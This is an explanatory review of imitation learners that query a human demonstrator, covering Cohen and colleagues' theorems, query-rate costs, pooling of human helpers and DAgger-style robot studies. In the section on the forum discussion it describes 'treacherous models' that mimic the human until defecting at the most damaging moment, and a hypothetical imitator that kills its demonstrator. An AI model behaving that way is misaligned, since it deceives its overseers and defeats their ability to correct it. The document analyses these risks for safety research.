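# Keeping a Human Demonstrator on Call for an AI Imitator: Costs and Competitiveness

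## How an imitator that asks a human works, and what it assumes of the human

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the imitator, learns to act from examples of how a demonstrator acts. The demonstrator might be a driver, a surgeon, or a clerk who handles invoices. The imitator receives a record of the situations the demonstrator met and what the demonstrator did in them, then picks its own actions, ideally with the same probabilities the demonstrator would have had. Engineers have used this method to steer cars since the late 1980s, and training a language model to continue human text is a version of it. Imitation is attractive partly because nobody has to write down what good work consists of. Another argument for it is safety. If the demonstrator would hardly ever do something disastrous, a good enough imitator should hardly ever do it either.

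### How one mistake leads to the next

The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats imitation as ordinary prediction of what the demonstrator did in a given situation. Ordinary prediction comes with guarantees when the cases in use resemble those in training, but an imitator's own actions determine which cases it meets next. For example, a thousand hours of recordings of a careful driver will contain almost no views from the hard shoulder, because the driver kept off it. If a program trained on them turns the wheel slightly wrong and ends up there, it has almost no examples to go by. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong too, and to take the car further from anything in the recordings.

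In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell derived a bound on an imitator's expected errors. If the imitator errs with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator visits, its expected errors over a task of T steps can reach about T²ε, rather than the Tε one might hope for. With one error in 10,000 decisions and a task of 100 decisions, that is an expected total of up to 1 instead of 0.01. According to the review of the theory in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), the growth in errors is milder when actions come from a discrete set, and changing the training objective may remove the dependence on task length. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous, like a steering angle, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task even if the physical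 system is stable.

When an imitator is in doubt about what to do, it can stop or ask. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) keep a small set of competing explanations of the demonstrator's behavior, all consistent with the recordings. The imitator acts only while these explanations imply the same action, and halts the first time they differ. Stopping suits a car that can pull over, although someone must still finish the trip. An imitator that asks instead has the live demonstrator choose the action, learns from the answer and carries on. Each such request is a query, and the query rate is the share of decisions that are queries.

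*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022, first circulated in 2021) gives the most general theory of an imitator that asks a human. Earlier proofs covered environments that restart, as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash, but not those where the program has a single car. The paper's other example is a sales representative who emails potential clients. A relationship with a client can't be restarted, and no simulator could anticipate what all the clients will want. The paper's imitator therefore has no separate training phase. It starts out ignorant in the one real environment and asks the human often at first.

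### When the imitator acts and when it asks

The imitator holds a large collection of models of the demonstrator. Given any history of actions and observations, each model assigns a probability to every action the demonstrator might take next. Each model also has a weight, which expresses how plausible it is that the model is the true one. When the demonstrator acts, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the action taken and then rescaling the weights to sum to 1. The imitator's own actions don't change the weights because they provide no evidence about the demonstrator.

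At every timestep the imitator then does the following.

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the top ones. A model stays in the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The threshold α is a small number that the designer picks in advance; a smaller α lets more models in.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any top model gives to that action, and performs the action itself with that probability.
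3. These lowest probabilities usually sum to less than 1. With the leftover probability, it queries, and the demonstrator picks the action.

In symbols, with $\pi'$ ranging over the top models, the imitator takes action $a$ unaided with probability $\min_{\pi'} \pi'(a)$, and the chance of a query is

$$\theta = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\pi'} \pi'(a).$$

Two models and two actions are enough to see it work. The demonstrator is a clerk who can pay an invoice or hold it for checking. Model A has weight 0.6, model B has weight 0.4, and α is 0.1, so both are in the top set. For the invoice now on the desk, they predict:

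| Action | Model A | Model B | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hold | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The imitator pays the invoice on its own with probability 0.5, holds it with probability 0.1, and asks the clerk with probability 0.4. If A is true, the clerk alone would pay with probability 0.9 and hold with probability 0.1. The imitator and clerk together pay with probability 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.86 and hold with probability 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.14.

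Disagreement between models triggers a query. If both models had given 0.5 to each action, the lowest values would have summed to 1 and the imitator would never have asked. It would have chosen either action with equal probability, because both models predict that the clerk does the same.

Suppose the imitator asks and the clerk pays. A's weight rises to about 0.73 and B's falls to 0.27. After four such answers in a row on similar invoices, B's weight is about 0.06, which is below the threshold, so B leaves the top set. With only A left, there is no disagreement and the chance of a query is zero. Since weights change only on queries, this imitator will never ask again. That is a bad outcome if B was the true model, which is why α matters. With α at 0.001, it would take twelve payments in a row to remove B. With a rich collection of models, queries gradually become rarer instead of stopping.

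### What the proofs establish

Cohen and colleagues prove five theorems about this procedure. Three of them need no assumption about how the human responds to being asked rarely or often.

Theorem 1 shows that queries become rarer, though there may be infinitely many of them. The expected sum of the cubed query probabilities over the infinite future is finite, but the bound is enormous. Theorem 2 addresses the danger in the clerk example. The chance that the true model ever leaves the top set is at most α divided by that model's initial weight. If B is the true model, this bound is 25% when α is 0.1 and 0.25% when α is 0.001. Theorem 3 shows that if the true model stays in the top set, the imitator's own action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's.

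Each of these is of little use without the others. For example, a program that always asks the human what to do imitates perfectly, but it is useless because the human still makes every decision.

Theorems 4 and 5 concern events rather than actions, which makes them more useful for a safety argument. Theorem 4 bounds how far the whole course of events under the imitator can diverge from that under the demonstrator. The divergence may keep growing, but more and more slowly, so that per timestep it goes to zero. Theorem 5 is the guarantee that unlikely events stay unlikely. If an event would have been very improbable had the demonstrator acted the entire time, its probability is also bounded when the imitator runs, and the bound goes to zero as the event gets more improbable under the demonstrator.

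While the true model is in the top set, the lowest probability any top model gives to an action cannot exceed the demonstrator's real probability for that action. Queries add at most θ times the real probability, so the imitator takes any given action at most 1 + θ times as often as the demonstrator would. In the invoice example, θ is 0.4 and holding is exactly 1.4 times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator. These factors multiply over a run of steps, so with query probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, a sequence of actions can be at most 1.4 × 1.2 × 1.1, or about 1.85, times as likely. As queries become rarer, the factors approach 1.

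This guarantee is weaker than its one-line summary suggests. The bound shrinks slowly, as a power of a logarithm, so if an event is a thousand times rarer under the demonstrator, the bound for the imitator falls by a factor of far less than a thousand. It also covers only the histories in which the true model never left the top set, so the failure chance from Theorem 2 must be added. To guard against a one-in-a-billion catastrophe, α therefore has to be tiny, which makes the imitator ask more often. The guarantee is relative to the demonstrator, so if the clerk often pays forged invoices, a perfect copy will too. Still, no earlier result gave even this much assurance for a learner that can't restart its world.

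### An answer within the timestep

The formal design does not model real time. In each timestep, either the imitator or the demonstrator picks an action and the world responds, and the step takes the same time either way. The later literature keeps this arrangement. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent with a mentor can do nearly as well as the mentor while its query rate goes to zero, even where some errors are irreparable. Their agent sees the state, decides whether to ask, sees the mentor's action if it asked, and then acts. They motivate this protocol with the examples of a backup driver and a doctor who oversees AI surgeons and is ready to take over. The model leaves out the cost of keeping the doctor ready, although Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available.

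Response latency is the time from a query to a usable answer, including network delay, waiting in a queue and the person's own thinking. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 70 metres in five seconds, so braking after a five-second wait is a different action from braking when the query was sent. A person already driving the car would also need time to think, but there would be no network delay or queue.

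This point came up soon after the paper appeared. Cohen and his co-authors announced the paper in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, where one commenter sketched a faster querying scheme for a simplified case. One of the scheme's safety assumptions was that asking the user can never make safe behaviour unsafe. The commenter said that we should question this but could let it slide for now. Another commenter questioned it, suggesting that if many careful systems run at once, they might all block and wait at the same moment.

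### The true person must be among the models

The second assumption, realizability, is that the true demonstrator is one of the models the imitator started with. In theory this is a weak assumption, because the collection can contain every program that runs within some time limit, and, as the *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* post points out, the imitator can have more computing power than the person it models. The models can also describe a demonstrator whose behavior is partly random or changes over the years.

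In practice, nobody has a list of programs that includes an exact model of a particular clerk. Cohen and colleagues name this as a main weakness and write that "in many contexts, the realizability assumption is infeasible". *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) isolates the error that arises when the learner's class doesn't include the expert. If the class is fixed, neither a better algorithm nor more computation reduces that error. The harm may still be limited if the class includes a close match. Goel and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind, which weakens gradually as the expert departs from the model class, and also as the expert in use departs from the expert in the recordings. But their guarantee is for an imitator that stops, in tasks of fixed length, and it may not carry over to one that asks and continues forever.

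A related worry is the quality of the human's answers. DAgger, the best-known method for learning from a live expert, has guarantees only if the expert answers from a very good policy. Real people give noisy suggestions, as *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) notes before building a noisy expert into its own model. Noise alone is not a problem for Cohen's imitator, because it treats a person's random slips as part of the behaviour to copy.

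### Why an inattentive person breaks the comparison

Theorems 4 and 5 also assume fairness. The history that the models and the demonstrator respond to includes the query record, which shows whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose each past action. The world is fair if its response to an action does not depend on that record, and the demonstrator is fair if their choice of action does not depend on it. A fair demonstrator's choice may still depend on the time of day and on everything that has happened so far, except who chose the past actions. For example, a demonstrator who gets sleepy after lunch every day is fair, but one who gets sleepy because no question has come for an hour is not.

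The proof relies on this assumption because the multiplication above compares a run of the imitator with a run of the demonstrator. The world and the person must be the same on both sides of the ratio, so that only the imitator's choices differ. Latency can also make the world unfair. If an action takes effect five seconds later whenever it comes from a query, the world's response depends on the query record. One commenter on the forum post doubted fairness because a user taking an action and an AI taking the same action are physically different events, and something might exploit the difference.

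Suppose the clerk misses 5 percent of forged invoices when checking every invoice in person, but 40 percent once the imitator handles nearly everything and passes on one invoice in a thousand, because the clerk has got used to things being fine. The clerk is still a demonstrator in the theory's sense, because a single rule describes both conditions, namely that the clerk's care depends on how often the clerk has had to act lately. If the imitator's collection contains that rule, realizability holds and so do Theorems 1 to 3. Queries then become rarer, and the imitator converges to the demonstrator.

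But the imitator converges to how the demonstrator behaves in the history that actually took place. In that history the clerk is seldom asked and is inattentive, so the imitator accurately learns to let 40 percent of forgeries through, as the clerk does.

The guarantee no longer holds relative to a clerk who had done all the work. A forged invoice now gets paid eight times as often as it would have been with that clerk. The imitator's uncertainty can't explain this increase, because θ is at most 1 and so the factor 1 + θ is at most 2. The gap also widens with repeated forgeries. If the misses are independent, ten forgeries in a row would get past the fully occupied clerk about once in ten trillion tries, but past the copy of the idle clerk about once in ten thousand. Theorem 5 was supposed to keep this kind of event unlikely.

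The falling query rate established by Theorem 1 is the reason to build the system, but it also changes the clerk and causes the lapse. An imitator whose models did not allow for boredom might do better here, because it would keep what it learned in the first busy weeks, but then its collection of models would not include the true clerk and none of the theorems would apply. Other theories of asking for help exclude this problem by assumption. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), for example, gives the mentor a fixed policy while requiring the rate of queries to go to zero.

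An extreme version appears in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. A commenter imagined that α was badly chosen, the true model had dropped out of the top set, and the remaining models all favoured killing the demonstrator. Once the demonstrator is dead, queries return a blank action, and the imitator gradually settles on doing nothing, as its demonstrator now does. The scenario requires a failure that Theorem 2 makes improbable, but it shows that convergence to the demonstrator guarantees little if the imitator's actions can change the demonstrator.

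We need experiments and records from systems in use to find out whether people who are seldom asked become careless, and by how much, because mathematics can only establish what follows if they do.

### Five costs

Anyone who keeps a demonstrator on call therefore has to deal with delay, inattention, drift, rubber-stamp answers and pressure to remove the human. Drift is change over time in how the person would act in the same situation, for example because they have stopped practising the work. An imitator that now rarely asks the person will be slow to detect this change.

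In the formal design, a query is an open question. The clerk receives the invoice and decides what to do, so there is no proposed action to rubber-stamp, or approve without examining. Many real systems instead propose an action and ask the person to approve it. If the person approves by habit, and the imitator updates its weights as though the person had chosen that action unprompted, the models that predicted the action gain weight and the imitator grows more confident in whatever it was about to do.

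The pressure to remove the human comes from competition and expense, which the mathematics doesn't cover. One commenter on the forum post argued that an imitator cannot do much better than its demonstrator, so if some other approach produces superhuman AI, there will be a "massive incentive to ditch it". In *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) count human effort as a cost alongside computation and energy. They note that fewer interventions may save money, but that withholding necessary help can undermine safety. The theorems deal with the number of queries, but an employer has to pay someone to be available whether or not the imitator asks anything. That expense stays the same as the query rate falls, so the cost per answer rises.

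## A simulated travel agency: how many questions, and what each answer costs

Cohen and colleagues tested their imitator on one small simulated problem. A high-end travel agency has three fussy clients, and on some nights one of them wants a restaurant. Their agent answers four yes-or-no questions for a colleague, who then finds the place. The questions are whether the restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian dishes, have a Michelin star, serve unfamiliar local specialties, and look good on Instagram. The agent goes by feel and likes some variety, so the same client may get local specialties one night and not the next. The imitator is meant to make most of these choices for her.

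The demonstrator is a program that, for each client and each of the four features, answers yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Twelve such probabilities describe the agent completely, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible agents. The imitator has all of them as its models, so realizability holds by construction. Fairness also holds, because the probabilities never change. Unlike a person, the program always answers at once and never gets bored, so the experiment measures only how many questions an imitator needs.

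The clients quit if the recommendations stop looking like hers. Specifically, a client leaves once the recommendations so far, taken together, are more than 100 times as probable under some other set of four numbers as under the client's own. For example, a client who always wants a Michelin star leaves the first time a recommended restaurant lacks one.

Cohen and colleagues set α, the threshold for taking a model seriously, to 10⁻¹⁴ and ran the simulation 20 times with different random seeds. Over 32,768 timesteps, the imitator asked 486.75 ± 52.63 questions on average, and no client quit in any run. With only 20 runs, the true rate of losing a client could still be as high as about one run in seven, at 95% confidence.

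### What counts as a decision

The imitator queried the demonstrator in about 1.5% of timesteps, but most timesteps contain no client request. The first client asks for a restaurant with probability 1/4 and the other two with probability 1/16 each, so a request comes in only 3/8 of timesteps. In the rest, the models all make the same prediction, that the agent does nothing. The imitator referred about 4% of the roughly 12,288 requests to the demonstrator.

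The second figure is the better measure of how much work the imitator saves. A designer can make almost any query rate look tiny by dividing time into short enough steps, without reducing how often the imitator needs help. For example, a car that asks for help once an hour has a query rate of about 0.003% if it picks a steering angle ten times a second.

Most of the questions also come at the start. Cohen and colleagues report the weights from one run after 1,000 timesteps, which imply that at least 140 questions had been answered by then, or at least 14% of timesteps. If that run had the usual total number of questions, the rate over the remaining timesteps was about 1%.

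### Why the imitator goes on asking when it is nearly sure

The same weights show what a very small α does. By timestep 1,000, the agent had answered 44 questions about the second client. In the leading model, this client always wants a Michelin star and an Instagrammable room, wants vegetarian dishes 2/3 of the time, and wants unfamiliar specialties 1/3 of the time. The second-ranked model, which changes the vegetarian figure to 1/3, had about 1/260,000 of the leading model's weight.

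With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the rival is still in the top set, as are several models far less plausible than it, even though most people would call that settled. Take the recommendation "few vegetarian dishes, a star, no unfamiliar specialties, Instagrammable". The leading model gives it a probability of 0.22, but the lowest probability from any top model is 0.11, so the imitator makes this recommendation unaided with probability 0.11. The lowest probabilities for all sixteen possible recommendations add up to 0.37, so the next time this client wanted a restaurant, the imitator would have asked the agent with probability 0.63.

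If α had been 10⁻⁵, the same 44 answers would have left only models that match the leading one on this client, and the imitator would have stopped asking about the client. But it would have lost Theorem 2's assurance that the true model is unlikely to drop out. If all 531,441 models start with equal weight, the chance of the true model dropping out is at most about one in 190 million when α is 10⁻¹⁴. When α is 10⁻⁵, the theorem's limit on that chance is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. A good part of the 487 questions therefore went to guarding against models that were almost certainly wrong.

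### How slowly the proven rate falls

A simulation with twelve unknown numbers can't tell us how many questions a richer problem would need. Theorem 1, the limit on the expected sum of cubed query probabilities, applies to any problem that meets its assumptions. In symbols, with θₜ for the probability of a query at timestep t, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\right] \le B,$$

where B is a constant that depends on the number of available actions, on α and on the starting weight of the true model.

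Employers don't pay for cubed probabilities, so it helps to turn this into a statement about the average query rate. Over the first T timesteps, the average of θ³ is at most B/T in expectation. The cube of an average is never larger than the average of the cubes (this is Jensen's inequality). The average query rate is therefore at most

$$\left(\frac{B}{T}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The imitator has to run a thousand times as long to cut this limit tenfold. If the limit was 10% after a month, it would reach 1% after 83 years.

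The theorem also allows the imitator to keep asking questions forever. Suppose the query probability at timestep t is 1/√t. The cubes of these probabilities never add up to more than about 2.6, so the theorem is satisfied for any B above that. But the expected number of questions is about 200 in the first 10,000 timesteps and 2,000 in the first million, and it grows without limit. The theorem rules out a rate that stays at 1% forever, because each timestep would add a millionth to the sum of cubes, which would eventually pass B.

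For the travel agency, with equal starting weights, the bound B on the sum of cubed query probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. That would allow the imitator to ask at every timestep for 2 × 10⁵⁰ timesteps, which would take more than 10⁴³ years at 1,000 decisions an hour. In the simulation, the sum over the whole run can't have averaged more than about 487, since a cubed probability is never larger than the probability, so the bound was too high by a factor of at least 10⁴⁷.

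This gap is not evidence that the imitator is inefficient. Cohen and colleagues call their route to the proof "fairly circuitous" and don't know whether the bound's dependence on α, which is 1/α³, can be improved. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, that factor alone is 10⁴². But the gap does prevent anyone from using the theorem to decide how many people to hire. Somebody planning a real system would have to measure the query rate, and would have no proof that next month's rate will resemble last month's.

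Later theory doesn't fill the gap. Plaut and colleagues bound how far their agent's total reward can fall short of its mentor's. The bound grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of timesteps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average shortfall per timestep takes about four million times as long. They describe their agent as "becoming self-sufficient", but an agent whose query rate goes to zero may still never stop asking questions, as in the example of 1/√t.

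Even letting the query rate fall to zero over time is safe only with extra assumptions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* proves that, in general, an agent whose query rate goes to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor could certainly have avoided one. The agent can avoid this if the mentor's way of acting comes from a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting where mistakes can be undone.

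### A total or a percentage

In the 2021 discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano began by asking about the number of questions. He gave an example with N models of the human, one of them right, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On most decisions, a single wrong model dissents. On one decision, all the wrong models agree on the catastrophic action. Nobody can identify that decision in advance, so the imitator must ask about all N. With as many models as the travel agency has, that would be half a million questions, and a realistic collection of models would be vastly larger.

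Cohen conceded the point and added that the bound he had proved was even worse. But he thought the example was unrealistic, because an early answer will usually contradict many models at once. If each answer eliminated half of the remaining models, about 19 answers would reduce 531,441 models to one. The simulated travel agency needed 487, which is much closer to 19 than to half a million. It is an easy case, though, because its models are simple lists of numbers and nobody chose them to make the problem hard.

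Christiano was thinking of what the discussion calls treacherous models. A collection that contains every program up to some size might include programs that amount to planners with their own aims, which predict the human correctly until a wrong prediction would do the most damage. If there are a billion of these models and the operators are willing to answer a billion questions, Christiano argued, competent models would spread out their attempts, so the operators should expect at least as much harm as the models could do at their billionth-best opportunity.

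Cohen doubted that treacherous models would spread out their attempts. Some moments matter far more than others, so many of the models would pick the same ones, and a single question can expose all the models that err together. No individual model gains anything by helping to exhaust the operators' patience. Cohen also rejected the idea of a fixed stock of questions. He was thinking of "the long-run percentage of query-timesteps that we would tolerate", so delaying an attempt could count as a success even if the attempt still triggers a question when it comes.

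For the person who pays the demonstrator, Cohen is right to count the rate of questions rather than the total, since someone who can comfortably answer one question an hour can do it for an entire career. This is a less complete reply to Christiano, because a tolerated percentage is also a limit. If the models disagree more often than that, the operators must either find more people or leave some questions unanswered. Cohen and Christiano also discussed a stricter standard, under which the chance of catastrophe may exceed the demonstrator's own by only a small fraction ε. Christiano thought the number of questions must then grow at least in proportion to 1/ε, so a margin ten times tighter would take at least ten times as many questions. Cohen doubted that one could do better, and hadn't proved that his method could meet the standard at all.

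In Cohen's design, the operators choose α but can't directly set how often the learner asks. Other methods let the user set this rate. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) calibrates its threshold for asking on situations the learner has already met, so that a percentage chosen by the user directly controls the expected query rate. This is convenient for staffing, but a learner that asks in a fixed share of situations may ask when it isn't uncertain or fail to ask when it is. The calibration is also reliable only to the extent that new situations resemble past ones.

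### The price of one answer

Suppose a demonstrator earns $60 an hour, takes a minute to answer each question, and serves an imitator that makes 1,000 decisions an hour. Without the imitator, making those decisions at a minute each would take about 17 people and cost $1,000 an hour.

If the imitator asks about 6% of the time, it sends 60 questions an hour and keeps one person fully busy (ignoring, for now, that some questions would arrive while she is still answering another). The wage bill falls from $1,000 an hour to $60, and each answer costs $1, the wage for a minute of her time. If the query rate falls further, the bill stays at $60, because the employer can't hire less than one person and she has to be there when a question comes.

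At a query rate of 0.01%, the imitator asks once every ten hours. The employer pays $600 for those ten hours and gets one answer. About $1 of this pays for the minute in which she thinks about the question and $599 pays for her readiness. In general, with a wage of W dollars an hour, N decisions an hour and a query rate of q,

$$\text{price per answer} = \frac{W}{qN}.$$

If the query rate falls tenfold, each answer becomes ten times as expensive, and the cost per decision stays at 6 cents. That is well below a dollar, but a better imitator doesn't reduce it. Over the ten hours, the demonstrator does one minute of work.

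This standing cost comes from questions that need immediate answers. If the travel agency's clients ask on Monday for a restaurant on Saturday, the agent can do other work all day and answer the imitator's questions before she goes home. Each answer then takes a minute of her time, however often the imitator asks. Cohen and colleagues aim to free up some of the demonstrator's time, which works when questions can wait but not when the imitator is driving a car in traffic, because the person has to be watching, or close to it, when a question comes.

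### Sharing one person among many imitators

The obvious remedy is to have one demonstrator serve many imitators. If 100 imitators each make 1,000 decisions an hour and ask about 0.01% of them, the demonstrator gets ten questions an hour and each answer costs $6.

| Query rate | Price per answer, one imitator | Price per answer, 100 imitators |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $6 | about $1 (17 people) |
| 0.1% | $60 | $1.20 (2 people) |
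| 0.01% | $600 | $6 (1 person) |
| 0.001% | $6,000 | $60 (1 person) |

Pooling makes the standing cost small, but only if several things are true.

One assumption is that the questions arrive independently. Ten one-minute questions an hour occupy a sixth of the demonstrator's time, so if they come at random, one question in six arrives while she is busy. The average wait is only about six seconds. An employer could lower the price to $1.20 by giving her 500 imitators, but then five questions in six would have to wait, and the average wait would be two and a half minutes. Questions with a common cause, such as a power cut that confuses a whole fleet of cars, would arrive together and wait much longer.

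The arithmetic also depends on each answer taking only a minute. The travel agent can pick a restaurant quickly because she knows her three clients. With 100 imitators she might have 300 clients, most of whom she hasn't thought about for weeks. If reading up on the client brings each answer to six minutes, ten questions fill her hour, and because they arrive irregularly, the queue will keep growing.

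The guarantee compares the imitator with a demonstrator who handles a single stream of decisions. Someone who switches between 100 streams may decide differently, for instance because three questions in a row from other imitators have tired her, and those questions don't appear in the history of the imitator that asks the fourth. If the system runs day and night, "the demonstrator" is also four or five people on a rota, since a week has 168 hours and a working week about 40. A model of the demonstrator can allow for the time of day, and so for who is on shift, but the collection of models then has to cover the whole rota, including whoever joins next year.

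Lastly, the pool has to grow as the query rate falls, or the price per answer goes up. If the rate drops from 0.01% to 0.001%, the price per answer with 100 imitators rises back to $60, and it takes 1,000 imitators to bring it down to $6 again. The query rate may fall sooner if imitators share their answers, since each then learns from questions the others asked.

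## Robots that ask for help under a limit on human attention

The program that stood in for the travel agent was always available and answered instantly. Robotics researchers have run similar experiments with real people, who have to stop what they are doing to help a robot. Most of their methods descend from DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). DAgger lets the learner act, asks the expert what they would have done in every situation the learner reached, adds the answers to the training data and retrains. A learner that drifts onto the hard shoulder therefore gets examples of how to leave it. But the expert has to label every situation, so DAgger saves no human work during training.

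Later methods need less help from the person. In HG-DAgger (2019), a person watches the robot and takes over when it seems to be going wrong. The robot gets help only when it needs it, but the person must watch constantly. SafeDAgger (2017) trains the robot to predict when its action would differ widely from the person's and to hand over control when it does. Each action the person takes while in control is a query in the sense used so far, and an unbroken run of queries is a call.

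### Fewer and longer calls

SafeDAgger often takes control back after one or two actions and then calls again. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, worked out what this costs the person, who must drop other work, take the controls and understand the situation each time. Let L be the time that one switch of control takes, in either direction, measured in units of one action. Ten calls of two actions each involve 20 switches and cost 20L + 20. Two calls of ten actions each cost 4L + 20. In general the burden on the person is

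$$B = L \cdot C + D,$$

where C is the number of switches and D is the number of actions the person takes.

LazyDAgger makes calls less frequent and longer by using separate thresholds for starting and ending them, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 21.

1. While the robot is in control, a classifier predicts whether its next action would differ from the person's by more than an upper threshold. If so, the robot calls.
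2. While the person is in control, the program compares each of their actions with the one it would have taken, so it no longer has to rely on the classifier's prediction.
3. The robot takes over again only when the real difference falls below a lower threshold.

During training, the program also adds small random disturbances to the person's actions, so that it gets examples of the person recovering from a wider range of situations.

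In the main test with a human helper, a robot had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align its corners and fold it into a triangle. The robot had learned from 20 demonstrations and did not learn further during the test. Without help, it failed all ten trials. With SafeDAgger's rule it succeeded in two of ten, with 53 switches and 34 human actions in total. With LazyDAgger's rule it succeeded in eight of ten, with 21 switches and 43 human actions. LazyDAgger takes less of the human's time whenever a switch takes more than 0.28 times as long as an action. If a switch takes as long as five actions, LazyDAgger takes as much time as 148 actions and SafeDAgger as much as 299.

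The person also took 48% of all actions under LazyDAgger's rule, compared with 24% under SafeDAgger's, so some of the extra success came from having a human do nearly half the task. Cohen and colleagues describe this trade as more queries in total in exchange for fewer periods of querying. Their own imitator makes a new random choice at every timestep about whether to ask, which could scatter its questions. Longer calls wouldn't weaken their guarantee, because while a fair demonstrator is in control, every action has exactly the probability the demonstrator gives it.

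Both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the robot didn't ask for help, even though its action was far from what the person would have done. Three of SafeDAgger's eight failures had the same cause. No threshold helps if the classifier is confident and wrong, and neither method bounds how often this happens. Theorem 2 does provide such a bound for Cohen's imitator when its assumptions hold. The setting also assumes that the task can pause while control passes between the robot and the person, as it can with a cloth on a table.

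### A budget that limits calls but not work

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the user choose in advance how often the robot may call for help. A budget of 0.01 means calls should start in about 1% of timesteps.

The robot calls for help when either novelty or risk exceeds a threshold. It measures novelty by training five neural networks on different samples of the demonstrations and checking how much their proposed actions differ. Risk is an estimate of the chance that it will fail to finish the task from its current position. Risk matters because a familiar situation can still be difficult. When a robot threads a ring over a peg, for example, every demonstration includes the last centimetre, but a small error there ruins the attempt. With a budget of 1%, the program sets each threshold so that only 1% of the situations the robot has visited so far exceed it.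 The person keeps control until their actions agree closely with the robot's and the estimated risk has fallen below its median.

Hoque and colleagues trained a simulated arm on the ring-and-peg task for 10,000 timesteps with each method, while a person helped through a keyboard. They then tested each trained arm without human help. The counts of human actions below exclude the 2,687 that every method received as demonstrations beforehand.

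| Method | Calls in training | Human actions in training | Successes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24 of 100 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48 of 100 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73 of 100 |

ThriftyDAgger kept roughly to its budget, with calls starting in 0.84% of timesteps. But each call lasted about 49 actions, so the person was in control for 42% of the time. Planning staffing from the budget would have underestimated the person's time by a factor of about 50. Compared with SafeDAgger, ThriftyDAgger saves the person time only if each switch of control takes longer than about five actions.

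The best-performing method also received by far the most teaching, so the table can't show how much of its success came from well-timed calls. But the amount of teaching doesn't fully explain the results, because a version without the novelty trigger received about 2,550 human actions, well above HG-DAgger's total, and succeeded only 49 times.

When the trained arm could call for help, it succeeded in all 20 trials, and the person took 20% of the actions. In another test, a real surgical robot had to route a cable around four pegs. It succeeded in all 15 trials with the person taking only 2.4% of the actions, compared with 12 of 15 without help. With so few trials, the true failure rate with help could still be above one in ten.

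### Ten minutes with three robots

Ten people aged 18 to 37 then each supervised three simulated arms doing the ring-and-peg task. Between calls, they played Concentration, a card game in which players find matching pairs from memory. A chime sounded when a robot needed help, and robots that called at the same time waited in a queue. Participants did not play the card game with HG-DAgger, because they had to watch all three robots. Each person tried all four methods in random order, for 350 timesteps per method.

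| Method | Calls | Human actions | Seconds at the controls | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 533 of 793 | 5.1 | none (no game) |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 448 of 613 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 415 of 610 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 365 of 626 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Participants did best with ThriftyDAgger at both the robots' task and their own. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated mental demand and frustration about the same for ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger, but significantly higher for HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. They found it cumbersome to keep track of three robots at once under HG-DAgger. Under SafeDAgger, they complained that they couldn't make progress in the game and that the robots kept asking for help in very similar situations.

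Unlike in the training runs, total human work fell along with the number of calls here, so longer calls don't always mean more work. But even with the best method, the person was at the controls for 58% of the session. If calls per robot stayed the same, five robots would take up nearly all of one person's time, and six would need more than one person.

These were easy conditions for a human on call. Under ThriftyDAgger, a call came about every 80 seconds in a ten-minute session, and participants were told to drop the game as soon as they heard the chime. We can therefore learn little from the study about someone who gets one call in ten hours, in the third month of the job. Response time also hardly mattered, because the simulator waits for a keystroke when the person is in control. Every attempt at the task ended with a reset, as in all the experiments of this kind that Cohen and colleagues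 review.

### Which robot gets help first

In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied rules for deciding which robots to help first when there aren't enough people to help them all. Their program gives every robot a priority score at each timestep and sends free helpers to the robots with the highest scores. A helper stays for a minimum time, to avoid rapid switching. Under the rule they favour, robots that have failed and need a physical reset come first, then robots that are uncertain what to do, then robots that are likely to fail soon. At the start of training, the rule leaves failed robots idle, because people are more useful teaching than resetting robots that will soon fail again.

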